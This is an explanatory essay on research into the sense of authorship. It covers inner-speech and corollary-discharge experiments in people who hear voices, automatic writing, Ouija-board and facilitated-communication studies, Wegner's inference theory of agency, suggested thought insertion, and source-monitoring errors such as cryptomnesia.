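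When 30 people did the task aloud, in a soft voice, the N1 was again smaller for matching syllables than for differing ones. Unexpectedly, it was smallest when they only listened. Whitford and colleagues suggest that even the matching sound was a surprise, because it was louder than the participant's own speech and in a stranger's voice. The voice in the silent version was also a stranger's, so they also have to assume that predictions for inner speech contain less detail about how the voice will sound.

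### The same task in people who hear voices

Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, gave the silent task to 142 people in Sydney and Hong Kong. The patients had schizophrenia or a related disorder, and the researchers divided them by whether they currently heard voices. The table shows the average change in the N1, in microvolts, from its size when people only listened. The figures come from the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

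| Group | Silent syllable matched the sound | Silent syllable differed |
|---|---|---|
| 43 healthy people | 0.72 smaller | 0.18 smaller |
| 55 patients who heard voices | 1.38 larger | 0.44 larger |
| 44 patients who did not | 0.23 larger | 1.30 smaller |

Only the changes of 0.72, 1.38 and 1.30 were statistically significant. The healthy people showed the expected reduction. In patients who heard voices, a sound that matched their inner speech instead produced a larger response.

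This result supports a link between inner speech and voices, but the theory had led Whitford and colleagues to expect no reduction in these patients, rather than an increase. If the corollary discharge were just missing, a silent syllable should make no difference, so something else must have increased the response. They suggest that the patients' brains treat sounds that match their inner speech as unusually important. They had also expected patients without voices to resemble healthy people, but these patients did not. Poor concentration is unlikely to explain either result, because patients who ignored the instructions would have responded the same way in all three conditions.

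The results are less clear for the comparison that was most informative in healthy people, between matching and differing syllables. Both groups of patients had a larger N1 for matching syllables, and the gap was, if anything, wider in patients without voices (about 1.5 microvolts against 0.9). The size of the gap was not significantly related to how severe a patient's voices were. The two groups differed instead in how their responses compared with those in the listening blocks, where the task was different and people may have paid a different kind of attention. Relative to the listening blocks, patients with worse voices tended to have a larger N1 for matching sounds, but the correlation was weak (−0.22).

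So the experiment is good evidence that inner speech affects hearing abnormally in schizophrenia, and weaker evidence that this abnormality causes patients to hear voices. Whitford and colleagues suggest that a mild form of the abnormality may accompany schizophrenia in general and an extreme form may accompany voices, and they propose testing this by following people over time. Of the 44 patients without current voices, 28 had heard them in the past, and the responses of these 28 did not differ detectably from those of the 15 with no such history.

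It is also unclear what the corollary discharge is supposed to damp. On the usual account, the brain predicts how a silent "ba" will sound and compares this prediction with the silent "ba". Swiney and Sousa object that a silent "ba" is already a likeness of how saying it would sound, so the brain would be producing the same thing twice and comparing the two copies. They propose that inner speech *is* the prediction, so if prediction goes wrong, the silent words themselves come out strangely and fail to match what the person intended to say.

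The syllable experiments are compatible with this proposal. They show that silently saying "ba" changes the response to an audible "ba", but not that any mechanism dampens the silent one.

### Voices as memories

Voices may start as memories rather than inner speech. *Accounting for the phenomenology and varieties of auditory verbal hallucination* describes an account in which the person cannot keep irrelevant memories out of mind, and the memories that intrude have lost their context, such as where and when the event happened. Someone might then hear a sentence that a teacher once shouted at them without recognising it as a memory.

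Some evidence supports the first part. Patients with hallucinations had more intrusions in tests that required them to suppress irrelevant associations and memories. *A comprehensive review of auditory verbal hallucinations* reports that voices are also more common after trauma, in people with and without psychiatric illness. Some voices may repeat an abuser's exact words. *Voice phenomenology as a mirror of the past* found many links between voices and past trauma, but acknowledges that its method cannot show what caused the voices. Trauma could also make people anxious or lead them to expect threats, and either might produce voices without replaying a memory.

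### Voices as expectations

Another account holds that people perceive the world by combining what reaches their senses with what they expect. If expectations count for too much, a person may hear something that is not there.

Suppose a light usually comes with a faint tone, so a listener who sees the light considers a tone four times as likely as silence. This time there is no tone, and what reaches her ears is five times as likely if there is silence as if there is a tone. Together, these give odds of 4 to 5 for a tone, a probability of 44 per cent. If she gives her expectation double weight by squaring its odds, the combined odds become 16 to 5, a probability of 76 per cent, and she may well hear a tone.

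In 2017, Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett published an experiment much like this, using a method that dates from the 1940s. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes a task with 12 blocks of 30 trials, in which participants saw a checkerboard with either a faint tone, at one of several levels, or no tone. They pressed a button to say whether they had heard the tone and held it down longer the more confident they were. Trials without a tone became more frequent as the experiment went on.

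The participants were divided into four groups, based on whether they heard voices and whether they had sought treatment. All of them confidently reported some tones that had not occurred, but those who heard voices did so much more often. According to a mathematical model of their answers, they relied too heavily on their expectations.

Experiments have produced conflicting results. *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations* used spoken words and found that people more prone to hallucinations gave fewer false reports, although the statistical evidence for this was uncertain. Hearing a single tone is also very different from hearing a voice that insults someone in whole sentences.

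The expectation account and the corollary discharge account could both be right. In *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis*, Leptourgos and Corlett suggest that when the brain fails to damp the sensations its own actions cause, it compensates by relying more on its expectations about the outside world. Rossetti and colleagues favour a similar model of delusions of control. If Leptourgos and Corlett are right, people who damp these sensations least should report hearing the most tones that are not there.

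### Accents, several voices and people who are not ill

The voices people hallucinate are often unlike the voice in which they think. *Translating Neurocognitive Models of Auditory-Verbal Hallucinations into Therapy* describes voices with their own pitch and accent, groups of voices, and voices that comment on what the person is doing. Cho and Wu (2013), in *Mechanisms of Auditory Verbal Hallucination in Schizophrenia*, ask how inner speech in a person's own voice could turn into the voice of a neighbour. They prefer the simpler explanation that the auditory cortex becomes active spontaneously.

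Moseley and Wilkinson (2014), in *Inner Speech is not so Simple*, defend the inner-speech account but accept that some facts are hard for it to explain. Many voices refer to the hearer as "he" or "she", which people rarely do in inner speech. In reply, Cho and Wu (2014), in *Is Inner Speech the Basis of Auditory Verbal Hallucination in Schizophrenia?*, distinguish putting one's own thoughts into words from imagining speech, which may be somebody else's. Imagined speech can have any accent and any number of speakers, but a theory that relies on it also needs to explain why the person is imagining a neighbour's speech, for example.

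Memory explains the neighbour's accent most easily, because the person has heard the neighbour speak. It can explain several voices in the same way. It is a weaker explanation for a voice that says "now he's opening the fridge", since nobody may ever have said this to the person before. Inner speech fits that case better, because people often talk themselves through what they are doing. An expectation could supply an accent or a second speaker if the person expected one, but the account does not explain where that expectation would come from.

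The expectation account is better supported for people who hear voices without being ill, because its main experiment included voice-hearers who had not sought treatment and found the same tendency in voice-hearers generally. The inner-speech account can allow for milder failures of the signal in healthy people, but the syllable experiment did not include healthy voice-hearers. Trauma is more common in voice-hearers, whether or not they are ill, than in other people. This fits the memory account but does not explain why only some voice-hearers become ill.

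Since each account explains some voices better than others, there may be more than one kind of voice. *Better Than Mermaids and Stray Dogs?* suggests that some come from inner speech and others from memories that people did not mean to recall. If so, an experiment that groups all voice-hearers together could miss a strong effect in some of them. Whitford and colleagues had too few participants to separate the kinds of voice.

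### Trying to change the voices

All this evidence is correlational. To test what causes voices, researchers would have to interfere with the supposed cause. Opening the mouth wide prevents the small facial movements that prepare for speech, and *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* suggests that it may weaken voices. Such an effect would favour the inner-speech account, since voices that came from memory or expectation should not depend on jaw position. But holding one's mouth open is also distracting, so a fair test would compare it with an equally awkward hand posture.

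Leptourgos and Corlett propose a test using magnetic brain stimulation. If they are right, disrupting the cerebellum or the temporo-parietal junction, regions involved in predicting the effects of one's own actions, should produce hallucinations. Stimulating the auditory cortex would be less informative, even if it quieted voices, because voices could depend on that area whether they began as inner speech, memories or expectations.

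The obvious way to test the memory account is to treat the memory. *Trauma‐focused imaginal exposure for auditory hallucinations* describes a case series in which therapists had voice-hearers revisit a traumatic event in imagination. A case series has no comparison group, so improvement alone could not show that the memory had caused the voices. The evidence would be more convincing if the treatment reduced voices that repeated the trauma but not the patient's other voices.

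### Thoughts without sound

The syllable experiments partly answer Vosgerau and Newen's objection that thinking has no motor-like commands. According to Whitford and Ford, a signal from the motor cortex precedes inner speech, as it does speech aloud. Together with the matching effect, this suggests that a thought in inner speech can have both a command and a prediction. The experiments don't answer the objection for thoughts without words.

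Langland-Hassan once explained both voices and inserted thoughts as failures to match predicted and actual sensations. If soundless voices and inserted thoughts are often the same experience, as Ratcliffe and Wilkinson believe, results from people who hear voices may apply to some cases of thought insertion. But the 2025 experiment did not test patients with thought insertion as a separate group, and its N1 measures were unrelated to the overall severity of patients' delusions. A more relevant test would give the syllable task to people who experience thought insertion but have never heard voices.

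Even a clear result in those people would not fully explain why a thought seems to be someone else's. The N1 measures how strongly the brain responds to a sound, and a loud thought can still seem to be one's own. In thought echo, patients hear an outside voice speak their thoughts aloud but still recognise the thoughts as their own. Frith's patient had the reverse experience, in which the thought "Kill God" seemed to be Chris's but the patient did not describe hearing Chris say it.

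## Automatic writing, Ouija boards and suggested thought insertion in healthy people

Healthy people can also produce words without feeling that they are producing them. In automatic writing, a person holds a pencil and lets the hand write without deciding what to put down. Spiritualists took the results for messages from the dead. Late nineteenth-century psychologists were more interested in patients diagnosed with hysteria, some of whom seemed to have a second personality that could write and answer questions without the first one knowing.

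### Writing while reading a novel

Leon Solomons and Gertrude Stein, who later became famous as a writer, suspected that ordinary people could do most of what these second personalities did. *Normal Motor Automatism* (1896) describes how they tested this at Harvard. Stein pointed out in *Cultivated Motor Automatism* (1898) that she and Solomons had been the only subjects.

They began with a planchette, a small sliding board that holds a pencil. One of them rested a hand on it and became absorbed in a novel, while the other gave it a slight push. Once the arm was moving, it kept going. At first the reader could not tell whether the arm was moving by itself or the other person was still pushing. With practice the reader learned to tell, apparently from muscle tension when the arm lagged behind a push. But even then, neither kind of movement felt like the reader's own doing, so working out where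 a movement comes from is different from feeling that one is making it.

In a harder task, Solomons and Stein wrote down dictated words while reading a story. They distinguished four parts of the experience: hearing the word, having an impulse to write it, feeling some effort, and feeling from the arm that it had written. The effort disappeared first, but the writing still felt voluntary. When the impulse disappeared too, they heard the word and knew that the hand had written it, but the writing no longer felt like their own. Now and then they wrote five or six words without being aware of anything.

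Reading aloud was easier to make automatic. One of them read out something dull while listening to the other read an interesting story, and could get through a whole page without noticing. When the person reading the dull text suddenly became aware of their own voice, it seemed to be someone else's.

Finally, Solomons and Stein let the hand write freely. It produced grammatical sentences with little meaning, one of which began "Hence there is no possible way of avoiding what I have spoken of". Some phrases recurred for days. Often the writer expected a particular word without intending to write it, and watched with "idle curiosity" to see whether it would appear. They concluded that knowing what one is about to write is not enough to make the writing feel like one's own act. There must also be an impulse, which they suspected was a direct awareness of the command on its way to the arm. More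 than a century later, Christensen and Grünbaum made a similar suggestion, that the motor command may be enough for a sense of agency without any comparison.

The evidence comes from two trained observers reporting on themselves, and they had a theory to defend. They identified unconscious stretches only by finding afterwards that they had no memory of them, so they may have forgotten what they wrote. They replied that they often could not recall a single word but were sure they had been aware of each one as they wrote it, and that the real blanks felt different and came on suddenly. They admitted that awareness returned every six or seven words during the free writing, and that these moments may have supplied what little sense the writing made. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that fluent phrases can come without a feeling of authorship, but not that a long and coherent message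 can.

### Ideomotor action and the Ouija board

An ideomotor action is a small movement that follows from an idea or expectation without a felt decision to move. For example, when people hold a pendulum and think of it swinging in a certain direction, it tends to swing that way, and trying to prevent the swing can make it stronger. Wegner and Wheatley suggest in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) that people do not notice their own part in this because the pendulum is so hard to control. Moving the hand one way sends the weight the other way, and a badly timed attempt to stop the swing can keep it going. Dowsers have a similar problem, because a slight turn of the wrists can make a forked stick dip sharply.

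A Ouija board has the alphabet, the numbers and the words "yes" and "no" printed on it. Two or more players rest their fingers on a planchette, which here serves as a pointer, and ask a question. The planchette then moves from letter to letter, and the players usually report that they are only following it.

Gauchou, Rensink and Fels (2012), in *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions*, asked whether such movements can express knowledge that players do not realise they have. They tested 27 students who had never used a Ouija board.

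1. Each student answered 80 general-knowledge questions on a computer, such as whether Buenos Aires is the capital of Brazil, and marked each answer as known or guessed.
2. The student then sat down at a Ouija board with a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters. Both put on blindfolds.
3. The partner took off her blindfold and did not touch the planchette again, so only the student could move it.
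4. The student answered 16 questions with the board. Eight came from the first list and eight were new.
5. Afterwards, the student answered the new questions on the computer as well.

The analysis excluded six students, mostly because the planchette did not move or never gave a clear answer. The other 21 all reported that they had only followed the planchette, apart from a few jolts that five of them attributed to muscle spasms. They were surprised to learn that nobody else had been moving it. Several had suspected the partner of pushing it on purpose because it moved so well.

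When the students thought they were guessing, they were right 50 per cent of the time on the computer and 65 per cent with the board. When they thought they knew the answer, they did about equally well with both methods. Gauchou and colleagues concluded that the students using the board had drawn on knowledge that was unavailable to them when they answered deliberately.

However, the way they chose the questions weakens this conclusion. The eight old questions included four that the student had answered correctly and four that the student had answered incorrectly, so the computer score on those questions was 50 per cent by design. If the students' guesses were somewhat better than chance, this choice would have hidden it and made the board look better by comparison. The result also failed to replicate in a 2021 pendulum study by Dienes and Moga, which is listed in FORRT's replication database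 under *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions*. The study found no advantage for ideomotor answers when people had little confidence. It is relevant even though it didn't use a Ouija board, because the original claim was about ideomotor actions in general.

Twenty-one people moved a pointer to "yes" or "no" by themselves, and nearly every time they thought somebody or something else was moving it. This finding matters more for the sense of agency than any evidence of hidden knowledge, and does not depend on it.

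### How two players spell a name

Answering "yes" or "no" takes one movement of the planchette, but spelling a name takes several in the right order. It is not obvious how two players spell "Henry" if neither intends to.

Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions*, studied 40 people at a Ouija conference, 28 of whom owned a board. The players sat in pairs and wore cameras that tracked their eyes. In one part they spelled "Baltimore" on purpose, and in another they used the board as they normally would for about ten minutes. Two coders used the videos to note whether each player looked at a letter before the planchette reached it, which counted as predicting the letter.

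After poor recordings and one-word answers such as "yes" were removed, 143 answers from the ordinary sessions remained. Of these, 67 were meaningful and 76 were strings such as "STACW". Players were 37.9 per cent less likely to predict a letter in the ordinary sessions than when they spelled on purpose. When only the meaningful answers were counted, they were still 21.3 per cent less likely to do so. Their predictions improved by roughly 5 per cent with each successive letter of a word.

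Andersen and colleagues infer that the first letters are more or less random. After H and E, fewer words are possible, and after N and R nearly everyone expects a Y. The players' expectations then begin to guide the planchette, so they spell an answer that neither of them chose. At least one of the two players predicted the letters of meaningful answers about as often as a single player did when spelling on purpose.

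This last result is less remarkable than it sounds. If two players each independently predict 40 per cent of the letters, 64 per cent of the letters (1 − 0.6²) will be predicted by at least one of them. The comparison with "Baltimore" is also problematic because the players knew that word in advance, so they could look ahead to the next letter whether or not they felt in control. A fairer comparison would have had them deliberately make up a word together.

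The study does explain how ideomotor actions, which are usually slight and brief, can spell out a word. If each letter narrows the choice of the next, a small movement is enough at each step, even in a long message.

It also found that players' experiences correlated with their beliefs. Those who thought the board could contact spirits tended to report that the planchette had moved by itself (*r* = 0.53). Those who attributed the movement to the players' subconscious minds tended to report that the other player had pushed it and, to a lesser degree, that they had pushed it themselves. Even the sceptics seem to have underestimated how much they moved it. These are correlations, so feeling the planchette move by itself may also lead people to believe in spirits.

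### Writing in another person's name

Rosemary Crossley, a teacher, devised facilitated communication for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that can prevent speech. A trained facilitator is supposed to steady the client's hand at a keyboard without choosing the letters. People who had never spoken seemed to write meaningful sentences and, in some cases, long reports.

Researchers tested facilitated communication by giving the facilitator and the client different information. In 1993, Wheeler and colleagues showed them different prompts, and the typed answers matched the facilitator's prompts. Other researchers showed clients objects while the facilitator was out of the room, and the clients could not then describe the objects through the facilitator. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi note that successive reviews found no evidence that the clients were writing the messages.

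The mistake could do great harm. Medical Xpress' *Ouija board study highlights ineffective treatment for autism* (2018) describes a facilitator, Janyce, who typed with a client, Betsy. The messages accused Betsy's family of sexual abuse and led to criminal charges. Tests then showed Janyce that she had made up the accusations without knowing it. The charges did not go ahead, and 20 years later she published an appeal to other facilitators to examine their own behaviour.

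Janyce chose the words without feeling that she was choosing them, and she credited them to Betsy. The patient who heard from Chris seems to have made the same two errors about a thought. But Janyce had a reason to look for another author, since Betsy's hand was on the keyboard and the session was meant to let Betsy speak.

In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow studied the two errors separately. They first asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. On easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, the students were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random answers. They realised that their answers had not been entirely random, but underestimated how many were right. Knowing an answer evidently affects how people respond even when they are trying not to use it.

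In the next experiment, 19 students acted as facilitators. Each put two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a partner rested two fingers on top. The experimenter told the student that the partner would also hear the questions, and asked the student to press whichever key the partner's muscles seemed to favour. The partner, who was working with the experimenters, heard no questions.

The students answered 87 per cent of the easy questions correctly. When asked who had influenced the answers, they gave the partner 36 per cent of the credit on average, and every student gave the partner some. The amount of credit they gave was unrelated to how many questions they got right. Wegner and colleagues take this as a sign that producing the answers and crediting somebody else with them are separate processes.

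A further experiment supports this. Half of its 66 students watched a video that presented facilitated communication as a success, and the other half watched one that debunked it. The video made no difference to how many easy questions they got right. But students who saw the favourable video gave the partner 41 per cent of the credit, compared with 24 per cent in the other group. Those who saw the favourable video were also more inclined to agree that they had felt a pulse from the partner's finger just before answering.

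The error also occurs without touch, though touch may make it more likely. Students who only tried to empathise with a partner sitting nearby gave the partner 32 per cent of the credit, compared with 43 per cent among those whose fingers were touching, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

The credit figures may exaggerate how much people disowned their answers. They cover all 50 questions, half of which were about the partner's own life, such as whether the partner was a vegetarian. A student who guessed from the partner's appearance might reasonably say that the partner had influenced the answer. Also, 13 of the 19 students in the first facilitating experiment thought they had contributed more than the partner, whereas real facilitators usually claim to have contributed nothing. Real facilitators spend far longer facilitating, watch convincing sentences appear on the screen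 and often help openly, for example by typing the first letters of a word. Each small contribution is easy to overlook, and the finished text looks like somebody else's.

### Inferring one's own agency

Wegner thought that these cases reveal how the sense of agency normally works. On his theory, people do not directly perceive that they cause their actions. They infer it from three conditions:

- **Priority:** a thought about the act comes shortly before it.
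- **Consistency:** the thought fits the act.
- **Exclusivity:** nothing else seems to have caused the act.

Wegner and Wheatley illustrate the theory with a tree. Suppose a man looks at a branch on a windless day, thinks it is about to move, and sees it move. If this keeps happening, he will start to feel that he is moving the branch. He will not feel this if the branch moves before he thinks of it, if something else moves instead, or if he sees a lumberjack shaking the tree. Wegner and Wheatley argue that the feeling of having willed one's own arm to move is a conclusion reached in the same way, which is often correct but can be wrong.

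The theory accounts neatly for the cases so far. With a pendulum, the thought and the hand's movement are hard to match, so consistency fails. In facilitated communication and at the Ouija board, the movement has another possible cause. Janyce may have had the words in mind before she typed them, but she could attribute this to understanding what Betsy wanted to write.

If the theory is right, it should also be possible to make people feel responsible for something they did not do. Wegner and Wheatley tried this with 51 students. Each sat opposite a partner who secretly worked with the experimenters, and both placed their fingers on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor slowly around a picture of about 50 small toys. After about 30 seconds, the student heard music and was supposed to stop the cursor within a few seconds. The student also heard the name of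 an object, such as "swan", through headphones.

On four of the trials, the experimenters told the partner to steer the cursor to the object named to the student, such as the swan, and stop there. The student heard the word 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. The student then marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the mark to a score out of 100.

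The average for these forced stops was 52, close to the 56 that students gave for stops they were free to make. Scores were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition implies. On the free trials, hearing a word did not lead students to move the cursor towards the object, so they were probably not helping to steer it on the forced ones.

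The pattern over time was only just statistically significant. The partner often failed to force the right stop, which left 27 to 40 usable responses at each interval, and only eight students had usable responses at all four intervals.

The meaning of the scores is also debatable. The students' hands were on the board and moving with it, so they were taking part in the movement. Many said afterwards that they had been looking for the object they heard named. A student who hears "swan", looks for the swan and then finds the cursor on it may well have wanted to stop there, so "I intended to make the stop" is not clearly false. The experiment is better evidence that timing affects how people judge a shared action than that people felt they had performed someone else's action.

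Later research has tested the same idea with other tasks. In one experiment by Wegner and colleagues, participants looked in a mirror and saw another person's hands in place of their own. They felt more control over the hands if they heard each movement announced before it happened. According to *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action*, many studies have since found that people can feel agency over things they did not do, such as stopping a moving square or causing another person's eye movements. These are conceptual replications, so they support the general effect rather than the specific result with the toys. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a 2018 review, is more reserved, saying that a few studies give Wegner's theory some support.

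Solomons and Stein's free writing is an awkward case for Wegner's theory. The writer thought of a word, the hand then wrote that word, and nobody else was touching the pencil, yet the writing did not feel like the writer's own. Wegner cannot easily answer that the writer only expected the word and did not intend it, because he and Wheatley count expectations among the thoughts that can make an act feel like one's own. He could answer that the exclusivity condition was not met, because they allow that a habit or an unconscious tendency can compete with a thought as the apparent cause, and Solomons and Stein were convinced that the hand was working automatically. That answer may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost anyone who disowns an act will have some other cause in mind.

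Inference also has trouble explaining effects that seem to come from prediction, such as one's own touch feeling weaker than someone else's. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, cites this as a reason to combine inference with the comparator. Andersen and colleagues also interpret their results as support for combining the two, since their players predicted letters poorly and interpreted the movement according to their beliefs.

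Wegner and Wheatley explain thought insertion by a lack of consistency. Someone who is talking about the weather and suddenly thinks "Eat the wax fruit" may find the thought so out of place that it seems to be another person's. But healthy people often have stray thoughts without disowning them. Exclusivity looks like a more promising explanation, because a stray thought has no other plausible author unless the person already believes that somebody can put thoughts into their mind.

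### Suggesting that a thought is someone else's

Experimenters can supply that belief, most simply through hypnosis. Hypnotized people commonly report that an arm rises by itself after the hypnotist suggests that it feels light. Wegner and Wheatley explain this by exclusivity too. The hypnotist keeps announcing what will happen, so the person comes to see the announcements as the cause and their own thoughts as just repeating them.

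Eamonn Walsh and colleagues (2014), in *Using suggestion to model different types of automatic writing*, gave suggestions to people who were highly responsive to hypnosis. The participants wrote endings to incomplete sentences. Suggestions about the thought of the ending mainly reduced their sense of control and ownership over that thought, while suggestions about the movement of the hand mainly reduced their sense of control and ownership over the movement. Hypnosis without these suggestions also had a small effect.

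Walsh and colleagues then repeated the procedure in a brain scanner and published the results in 2015 as *The functional anatomy and connectivity of thought insertion and alien control of movement*. During both kinds of suggestion, the left supplementary motor area, which helps prepare voluntary movements, was less active. Areas involved in language were also less active during suggested thought insertion. During suggested control of the hand, activity rose in a network that includes the cerebellum and the parietal lobe.

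The scans make it less likely that participants were just saying what the hypnotist wanted to hear, though playing along might also have changed how they did the task, which would show up in a scan. The shared region is only weak support for Frith's idea that one mechanism covers moving and thinking. Participants were writing in both conditions, so a motor region would have been involved even when the suggestion was only about the thought. Having them complete the sentences silently would test the idea better.

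In *When our thoughts are not our own*, Swiney and Sousa (2013) led people to believe, without hypnosis, that when a particular thought occurred to them it might be either their own or one transferred from another person's mind. In fact, every such thought was the participant's own. Within five minutes, 72 per cent of participants had attributed at least one to the other person. They did so more often when the thought was negative and upsetting than when it was neutral.

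That is a high figure, but a single mistaken attribution was enough to count. Participants who had been told that some of the thoughts would come from somebody else may have felt they ought to identify a few, even if all the thoughts felt much the same. The difference between upsetting and neutral thoughts is harder to explain this way, because the instructions gave people no obvious reason to disown one kind more than the other. The difference fits Ratcliffe and Wilkinson's view that anxiety makes a thought seem to come from outside, although people may just prefer to blame somebody else for an unpleasant thought.

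In 2016, Jay Olson and colleagues published *Simulated thought insertion*, which used a fake brain scanner and techniques from stage magic. They told 60 people that the machine could read and influence thoughts, and asked them to choose numbers. In one task the scanner seemed to guess the number a person had chosen, while in the other it seemed to have made the person choose it. People felt less control over their choices in the second task and took longer to make them, and a second study found the same. Some said an unknown source had pushed them towards particular numbers.

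The slower choices are useful because they do not depend on what people say about their feelings. But they are ambiguous, since people who expect a machine to influence them may wait for it to do so.

Olson's participants were mostly closer to influenced thinking than to thought insertion, since they felt something had steered their choice. Swiney and Sousa's participants came closer to the clinical symptom, because they attributed the thought itself to another person. Neither experiment shows that a thought felt foreign in the way patients describe. The woman who said the alien thoughts did not feel the same, even when they could have been her own, was describing something she noticed in the thoughts themselves. The participants may only have been choosing between two labels.

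Even so, belief may change what people feel as well as how they label it. The students who had seen the favourable video reported more pulses from a finger that was not being used to answer anything. If the same happens in psychosis, a patient's report that inserted thoughts feel different would not show that the feeling came before the belief. This would help Langland-Hassan, who suggests that thought insertion is a persecutory delusion and needs to explain why some patients report a difference in feeling.

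The healthy participants had good reason for their mistake. A scientist had told them that a machine could transmit thoughts, or a hypnotist had told them what they would experience, and the effect was meant to end with the session. Usually nobody has told patients that Chris can put thoughts into their minds, yet they may believe it for years while everyone around them denies it.

Healthy people can also refuse to give up a false belief. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to answer questions by tapping a hoof. An investigator found that the horse was responding to slight movements von Osten made unknowingly, leaning forward when he asked a question and straightening up at the right number of taps. Von Osten rejected this explanation. But he had repeatedly watched the horse answer correctly, and his belief did not require anyone to have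 access to his mind.

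## Telling one's own words from another's: human memory and language models

Janyce, the facilitator who typed messages in Betsy's name, was wrong about who was choosing the words as she typed them. People make similar mistakes long afterwards, when they have only a memory to go on. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of telling a joke to the person who first told it to you.

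Source monitoring means judging where a memory, thought or text came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the standard account, in which people have to infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because the source is not recorded in the memory itself. A memory of something they heard usually includes sensory detail, such as the speaker's tone of voice, while a memory of something they worked out for themselves includes traces of the mental effort. People also consider what is plausible, and may decide that a remembered conversation was imaginary because they have never met the other person. *Source memory for advertisements* describes people deciding that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics.

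Any of these cues can mislead. An idea that came easily leaves little memory of effort, so people may later think somebody else suggested it. Johnson and her colleagues, like Wegner, treat authorship as something people infer. But their account also covers people who feel entirely in control while writing a sentence and then, a week later, credit it to someone else.

### Forgetting and bias

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each play a word game with a partner, and everyone thinks of 100 words. Later, Anna, Ben and Clara each sort the 200 words from their game into "mine" and "my partner's".

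| | Own words called "mine" (hits) | Own words called "my partner's" (misses) | Partner's words called "mine" (false claims) | Sources remembered | Guesses that are "mine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 50% |
| Ben | 64 | 36 | 4 | 60% | 10% |
| Clara | 64 | 36 | 36 | 28% | 50% |

The last two columns follow from the others if each player remembers the source of a proportion *d* of the words and guesses the rest, choosing "mine" with probability *g*. The proportion of hits is then *H* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*, and the proportion of false claims is *F* = (1 − *d*)*g*, so *d* = *H* − *F* and *g* = *F*/(1 − *d*).

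Ben and Clara disown the same number of their own words, so an experimenter who counted only those words could not tell that their reasons differ. Ben's memory is as good as Anna's, but when he is unsure he nearly always credits the word to his partner. Clara has no such bias, but she remembers less.

Psychologists use fuller versions of this model, which also allow for people not recognising a word at all. According to *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?*, experiments with these models suggest that expectations affect how people guess, not how well they remember. For example, if most of the words in a game came from the partner, players who cannot remember a word's source tend to guess that it was the partner's.

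### People who hear voices

If voices are people's own thoughts or silent words that they attribute to someone else, people who hear voices should be more like Ben than Clara. Psychologists call Ben's tendency an externalising bias.

*Externalizing biases and hallucinations in source-monitoring, self-monitoring and signal detection studies* (Brookwell, Bentall and Varese, 2013) combined 15 studies of patients with nine of non-patients. The clinical studies compared 240 patients who hallucinated with 249 who had similar diagnoses but did not. The non-clinical studies mostly compared people who were more and less prone to hallucinations. In both sets, hallucinations were associated with a moderate to large externalising bias.

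The bias was clear in source-monitoring tasks and in tasks where people listen for a faint sound. It was not statistically significant in self-monitoring tasks, where people judge their own speech as they produce it. If the comparator account is right, the bias should appear there too, because a failed prediction should matter most at the moment of speaking. But few studies used self-monitoring tasks, so the analysis may have missed a real effect.

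Emotional material produced effects about as large as neutral material did. This does not support Ratcliffe and Wilkinson's idea that anxiety makes a thought seem to come from outside, although an unpleasant word in an experiment is much less upsetting than a thought somebody dreads.

A newer meta-analysis, *Understanding Source Monitoring subtypes and their relation to psychosis* (Damiani, Donadeo and colleagues, 2022), helps to separate bias from poor memory. It found that people with psychosis were worse at source monitoring in general than healthy people, by 0.46 standard deviations. Patients with and without hallucinations differed only in certain errors, including externalising ones (0.41 standard deviations). So poor source memory seems to accompany psychosis in general, while the externalising bias is more closely connected with hallucinations. That connection is still loose, because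 if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient with hallucinations would make more externalising errors than one without them only about 61 per cent of the time.

Healthy people show the same tendency. *Monitoring what is real* reports that participants in such experiments often mistake something they imagined for something they perceived, and less often make the opposite error. Studies disagree about healthy people who are prone to hallucinations. Brookwell and colleagues found a bias in them, but *Testing continuum models of psychosis* reports no reduction in their ability to monitor sources.

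It is also unclear whether the bias leads to hearing voices or results from it. Someone who has heard voices for years has often experienced words that seemed to come from elsewhere, so when unsure about a word in an experiment, they might reasonably guess that it came from somebody else. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to measure the bias in people before they began to hear voices.

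### Unconscious plagiarism

People also mistake other people's ideas for their own, which psychologists call unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia. George Harrison wrote in his autobiography that he had not been aware of the similarity between his song "My Sweet Lord" and the older "He's So Fine".

In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had people take turns naming things such as sports and musical instruments, and later asked them to write down only their own answers. According to a Southern Methodist University blog, 75 per cent of the participants included an answer that another member of their group had given. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) reports experiments in which people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in a puzzle, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

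People in these experiments recalled only their own ideas, so the results could show when they stole an idea but not when they gave one away. Hollins, Lange and colleagues tested for both errors in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016). In one experiment, people took turns with a partner to name examples of categories such as fruits and sports, and 19 of them later listed both their own and their partner's answers. After a day, they credited 6.3 per cent of their own answers to the partner and 9.4 per cent of the partner's to themselves. After a week, the figures were 17.2 and 22.1 per cent. The difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically significant.

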